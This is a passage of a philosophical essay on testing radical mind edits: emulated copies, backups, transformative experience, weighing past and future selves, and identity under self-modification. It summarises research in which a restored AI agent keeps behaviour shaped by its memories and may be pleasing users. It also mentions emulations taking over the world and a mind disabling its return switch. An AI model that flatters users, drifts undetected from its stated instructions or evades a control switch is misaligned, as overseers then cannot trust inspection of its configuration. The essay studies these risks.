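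Fast emulations could shorten the wait. A copy running 1,000 times as fast as a brain would live through 50 years in about 18 days. She would need companions who ran at the same speed, including her brother, since the technicians want to know whether she goes on looking after him. They would have to emulate him too, and put thousands of copies of him through decades of depending on someone who might stop looking after them.

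### What the trials would do to the copies

Shulman expects that most experimental changes would leave emulations cognitively impaired or mentally ill. Suppose nine in ten candidate designs fail and the technicians need 20 copies to find out whether a design works. On average, they would damage 180 copies, or 180 people if the copies are conscious, before finding a design good enough for the large trial.

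Shulman thinks experimenters would have to delete the failures to free computing power for new attempts. Some people might agree to this in advance. Citing Hanson, he suggests that someone who cares mostly about psychological similarity might not mind being replaced by a copy of her made the previous night. To her, this would be no worse than waking up with no memory of a wild evening. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg describes such losses as partial deaths, which seem less bad than ordinary deaths.

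It is reasonable to compare deleting a copy who has lived for a day to forgetting an evening. But the woman has most reason to fear slow failures such as gradual madness, and a trial has to last for decades to detect them. By then, a healthy copy will have friends, work and memories that no backup contains, so deleting the copy would no longer be a small loss.

Her consent beforehand doesn't fully solve this either. Each copy would remember agreeing to the trial, but after the edit she might no longer agree, and a badly damaged copy might be unable to express an opinion. As Gizmodo reports, Sandberg points out that flawed emulations might experience their deficits and would have no representative on any ethics committee. The technicians could promise to keep every copy running, treat the sick ones and give the healthy ones a decent life, but testing a new emotion for one woman would then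 make them responsible for thousands of people.

Commercial experiments could turn out even worse. Shulman argues that if emulations had to compete for bare subsistence, they might have to adopt any change that raised productivity, even one that made insanity more likely or altered their values. He cites Bostrom's warnings that emulations with objectionable values might take over the world, and that unrestrained competition might remove happiness, humor and conscious experience from the future.

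Shulman also describes a way to keep values stable, which Hanson discusses in *Shulman On Superorgs*. Each copy of a mind would work for a short time and then be replaced by a fresh copy from the same saved state. No copy would live long enough to change, which prevents drift but makes the method useless to someone who wants to grow into a new kind of mind.

### Backups, small additions and predictions

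The technicians could make a backup of the woman before the edit and restart it if something went wrong. Her brother would then have his sister back, though she would remember nothing after the backup. A backup limits the damage from a failed edit but doesn't make failure less likely, and somebody has to decide when to use it. If the edited woman is happy as she is, she may refuse to be replaced. Restarting the backup anyway would result in two people with a claim to her home.

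She could also stay close to a design with a long record. Someone with one new emotion still has a mostly human mind, so much of what doctors know about people would apply to her. If she did well, she could be the prototype for people who wanted the same emotion and one more. Each newcomer would have companions who differed from them by only one emotion, and society could adjust gradually. But if each addition needs 20 years of observation, 100 additions will take 2,000 years. Trying each addition in a different person at the same time would be faster, but it would not show whether the additions work together, and 100 additions would leave 4,950 pairs to test.

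Another option is to have a more capable mind predict the result. Yudkowsky called growing up "a grownup-level problem" and imagined an AI that could foresee what an edit would do to a person. He added that it should do this without simulating her in such detail that it created a new person. That would be difficult, because a simulation detailed enough to reveal a slow descent into madness might itself be a person who really goes mad.

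The AI might not need to simulate her if it had a good enough theory of minds, just as engineers can tell that a bridge will stand without building it. But engineers trust their theory because many bridges have confirmed it. The AI's theory would have been confirmed only on existing minds, so it would be least reliable for a design unlike any of them. A mathematical proof of safety would also be unreliable if its assumptions about her brain were wrong.

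### What a prototype cannot prove

Suppose the technicians produce 3,000 people who have felt the reverse of pain since birth, and all of them live long, sane lives. The woman would then know that the design works, but none of those people had to change into it. Similarly, the existence of billions of women doesn't show that the man in Yudkowsky's example would survive becoming one.

Testing the edit on copies of the woman gives better evidence, because the copies start with her brain. They can show how many of her memories usually survive and whether she usually still wants to finish her book. But like a small trial edit, they can't show that she would still exist, and if one copy says she is still herself, thousands more saying so would add no evidence on that question. The trials can therefore satisfy the woman if she agrees with Parfit that connectedness is what matters, but they will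 leave her as uncertain as before if she thinks identity is a further fact.

### Three hundred contented vampires

The technicians have to define failure before they can count failures. In *Changing Emotions*, Yudkowsky warned, "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." A copy who had stopped loving her brother might say she had never felt better, and a trial that relied on her opinion would record a success.

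Paul's vampire example is similar. Suppose 300 of your friends have become vampires and none regrets it. By the rule of three, you can be 95 percent confident that at most one vampire in 100 has regrets. Few medical treatments leave so few patients with regrets, but most people would still hesitate to become a vampire.

Paul argues that to choose rationally, you would have to compare how good each of the lives open to you would be, and you can't do that for a vampire's life without knowing what it is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two changes that happen together in such cases: an epistemic transformation, in which a person learns what an experience is like, and a personal transformation, in which her core preferences and goals change.

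Your friends' reports help with the first problem, because they are evidence that people like you enjoy being vampires. They don't help much with the second, because the change that gave your friends new senses also gave them the tastes they use to judge their new lives.

Edited copies would be better witnesses than friends, since they began with the woman's own tastes. If a copy still loves her brother, still works on the book and says the new feeling is wonderful, the woman has good reason to believe her. If the copy has lost interest in both, her enthusiasm is much weaker evidence, because she would probably be just as enthusiastic about a change for the worse.

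### Weighing past, present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew faced a decision of this kind when he was considering whether to adopt a child. His current values might favor staying childless, while the values he would have as a parent might favor adopting. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. He argues that she should use her present beliefs about how likely each outcome is, but score each outcome by a weighted average of what it is worth to all these selves.

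Suppose the woman's selves score three possible outcomes from 0 to 10. The future self in each row is the one who would exist if that outcome happened. The last two columns show the weighted average scores under two sets of weights, given in the order past, present, future.

| Outcome | Past self | Present self | Future self | Weights 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | Weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
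| No edit | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| The edit works as planned | 4 | 8 | 9 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| The edit ends her love for her brother but leaves her content | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

If she considered only her present self's scores, she should accept the edit as long as the chance of losing her love for her brother was below one in eight. The first set of weights raises that limit to about one in three. With the second set, she should accept the edit even if she were certain to stop loving him, because her contented successor's score is weighted so heavily.

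The choice of weights therefore matters a great deal. A man deciding whether to adopt can reasonably give his future self a large say, since becoming a father probably won't change most of his other values. The woman has a less obvious reason to give a large say to someone whose contentment results from an editing mistake. She could give less weight to successors with few links to her, but some successors she would be glad to become might also have few links.

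The averages also depend on all her selves using the same scale. A mind with a new emotion might give its best days a 10 because they are far better than anything she has ever felt, or just because it gives high scores easily.

Pettigrew's method at least doesn't rely only on approval after the fact. In later work on nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them, Pettigrew considers testing a nudge by whether people approve of it afterward. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had objected that a nudge can pass this test just by changing people's values. Pettigrew looks for a better test based on his weighted averages, which also give weight to people's earlier values.

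### A forced return

One reader of *Changing Emotions* proposed a way to keep the original person as the judge. She would make the change temporary, with a return she could not cancel. After an hour, a year or even a century, she would go back to her old configuration with her memories as intact as possible. She would then decide whether to stay as she was or make the change permanent.

The plan addresses Yudkowsky's warning because the woman's return doesn't depend on her wanting it. It also seems to answer Paul, since she would choose after having the experience. The reader would try many changes this way, including ones other people had recommended, but admitted that it was no guarantee, because a person with conflicting desires might still choose a state she considered wrong.

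However, the woman may be unable to bring the experience back with her. If Yudkowsky is right that memories need the circuits that recorded them, her old brain couldn't recall what the reverse of pain felt like. She would remember only that she had liked it, which a copy could have told her. The technicians could leave the new circuits in place so that she could remember the feeling, but then she would not have fully returned to her old configuration.

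Remembering the feeling might also make her a worse judge. People who try heroin and then stop return to something like their old state with their memories intact, and some of them want it again more than anything. This craving doesn't prove that heroin is good for them. An untouched backup of the woman would have no such craving, but it would also know nothing about the experience.

The length of the visit is also a problem. An hour is too short to reveal madness that develops slowly. After a century, the edited woman might have a marriage and a profession that depend on her new emotions, and she might regard the return as her execution. Her original self agreed to it, but under Pettigrew's approach that self's values would be only one set among several to weigh. If she had become much cleverer, she might also find a way to disable the switch.

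### An agent whose old habits remained

A partial return of this kind is easier to try on an AI agent than on a person. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) used an agent with a file of instructions to answer carefully and acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced the file with one calling for short, decisive answers, and let the agent build up memories while it dealt with users who preferred speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original file but kept the memories.

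Each version of the agent handled five difficult workplace decisions, such as what to do about a suspicious payment. A second model scored the answers.

| Version of the agent | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Match with its current file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited file | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edited file, with memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original file restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

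The edit had raised the score for decisive style by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points remained after the restoration. Anyone who inspected only the file would have thought the agent was back to normal. The agent may just have been trying to please its users, though, since it still remembered that they liked quick and confident answers.

Tallam followed this with a pilot study of two other models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on ten tasks. It measured, without a judge, how far the meaning of each answer was from that of the original agent's answer. After the restoration, that distance was still 78 percent of its earlier size for GPT-4o mini and 80 percent for Claude Haiku. This evidence is limited because the memories in the pilot were 50 technical questions and answers that Tallam had prepared beforehand, so they contained no trace of the edit. Adding almost any text might have changed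 the answers about as much, and Tallam accepts that the pilot can't rule this out.

Clearing the memories as well would have solved the problem completely, because the model would then have received the same input as at the start. A full backup therefore works for an agent like this one. But the reader's plan deliberately leaves the woman's memories in place, because she needs them to judge the experience. In Tallam's first experiment, the memories kept the agent from returning to its old behavior.

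### When the edit changes the test

Someone who edits herself might also change how she judges whether she is still the same person. Suppose she has always thought that her loyalty to her brother makes her who she is. An edit weakens that loyalty and convinces her that her curiosity was what really mattered. She checks, finds that she is still curious, and concludes that the edit preserved her.

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, gives a mathematical account of this problem. It represents a system's states as vectors and uses three operations on them. U updates the system, D distinguishes its features, and R builds its description of itself out of those features. If UD = DU, it makes no difference whether the system updates itself before or after it distinguishes its features, so the update leaves the distinctions intact. If the order does make a difference, the discrepancy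 usually spreads to the self-description. For example, if R applies D twice, then:

UR − RU = (UD − DU)D + D(UD − DU)

The right side is normally zero only if UD − DU is zero, although the two terms can occasionally cancel.

Perrier calls self-modification weak if some criterion of identity stays fixed, and strong if the update alters every feature by which the system recognizes itself. After a strong modification, the system can be called the same only relative to a standard that somebody has chosen to hold fixed. Perrier argues that this undermines the usual picture of a superintelligence that rewrites itself completely but keeps its goals and identity. Existing systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine don't go that far, because they leave part of their self-evaluation machinery unchanged.

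But the mathematics doesn't show that every lasting criterion has to disappear. Suppose the woman recognizes herself by her patience, her caution, her love for her brother and her loyalty to her friends. An edit mixes her patience with her caution, and her love with her loyalty. It counts as strong because it alters all four traits, but it doesn't mix her temperament with her attachments. She could still recognize herself by that broader division, though it might be too broad for her to tell whether she still loved her brother in particular.

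She could also keep the standard outside the mind being edited. Perrier notes that engineers identify ordinary software by outside records, such as the history of its changes. The woman could leave a sealed description of the choices she would make, or ask her brother or an unedited copy of herself to judge her. An outside judge will apply the old standard even after she has stopped believing in it. That protects her from a bad edit, but the judge may also count a good change as a failure. George Eliot's father, for example, could have judged his daughter by her churchgoing and missed how much of her morality had survived.
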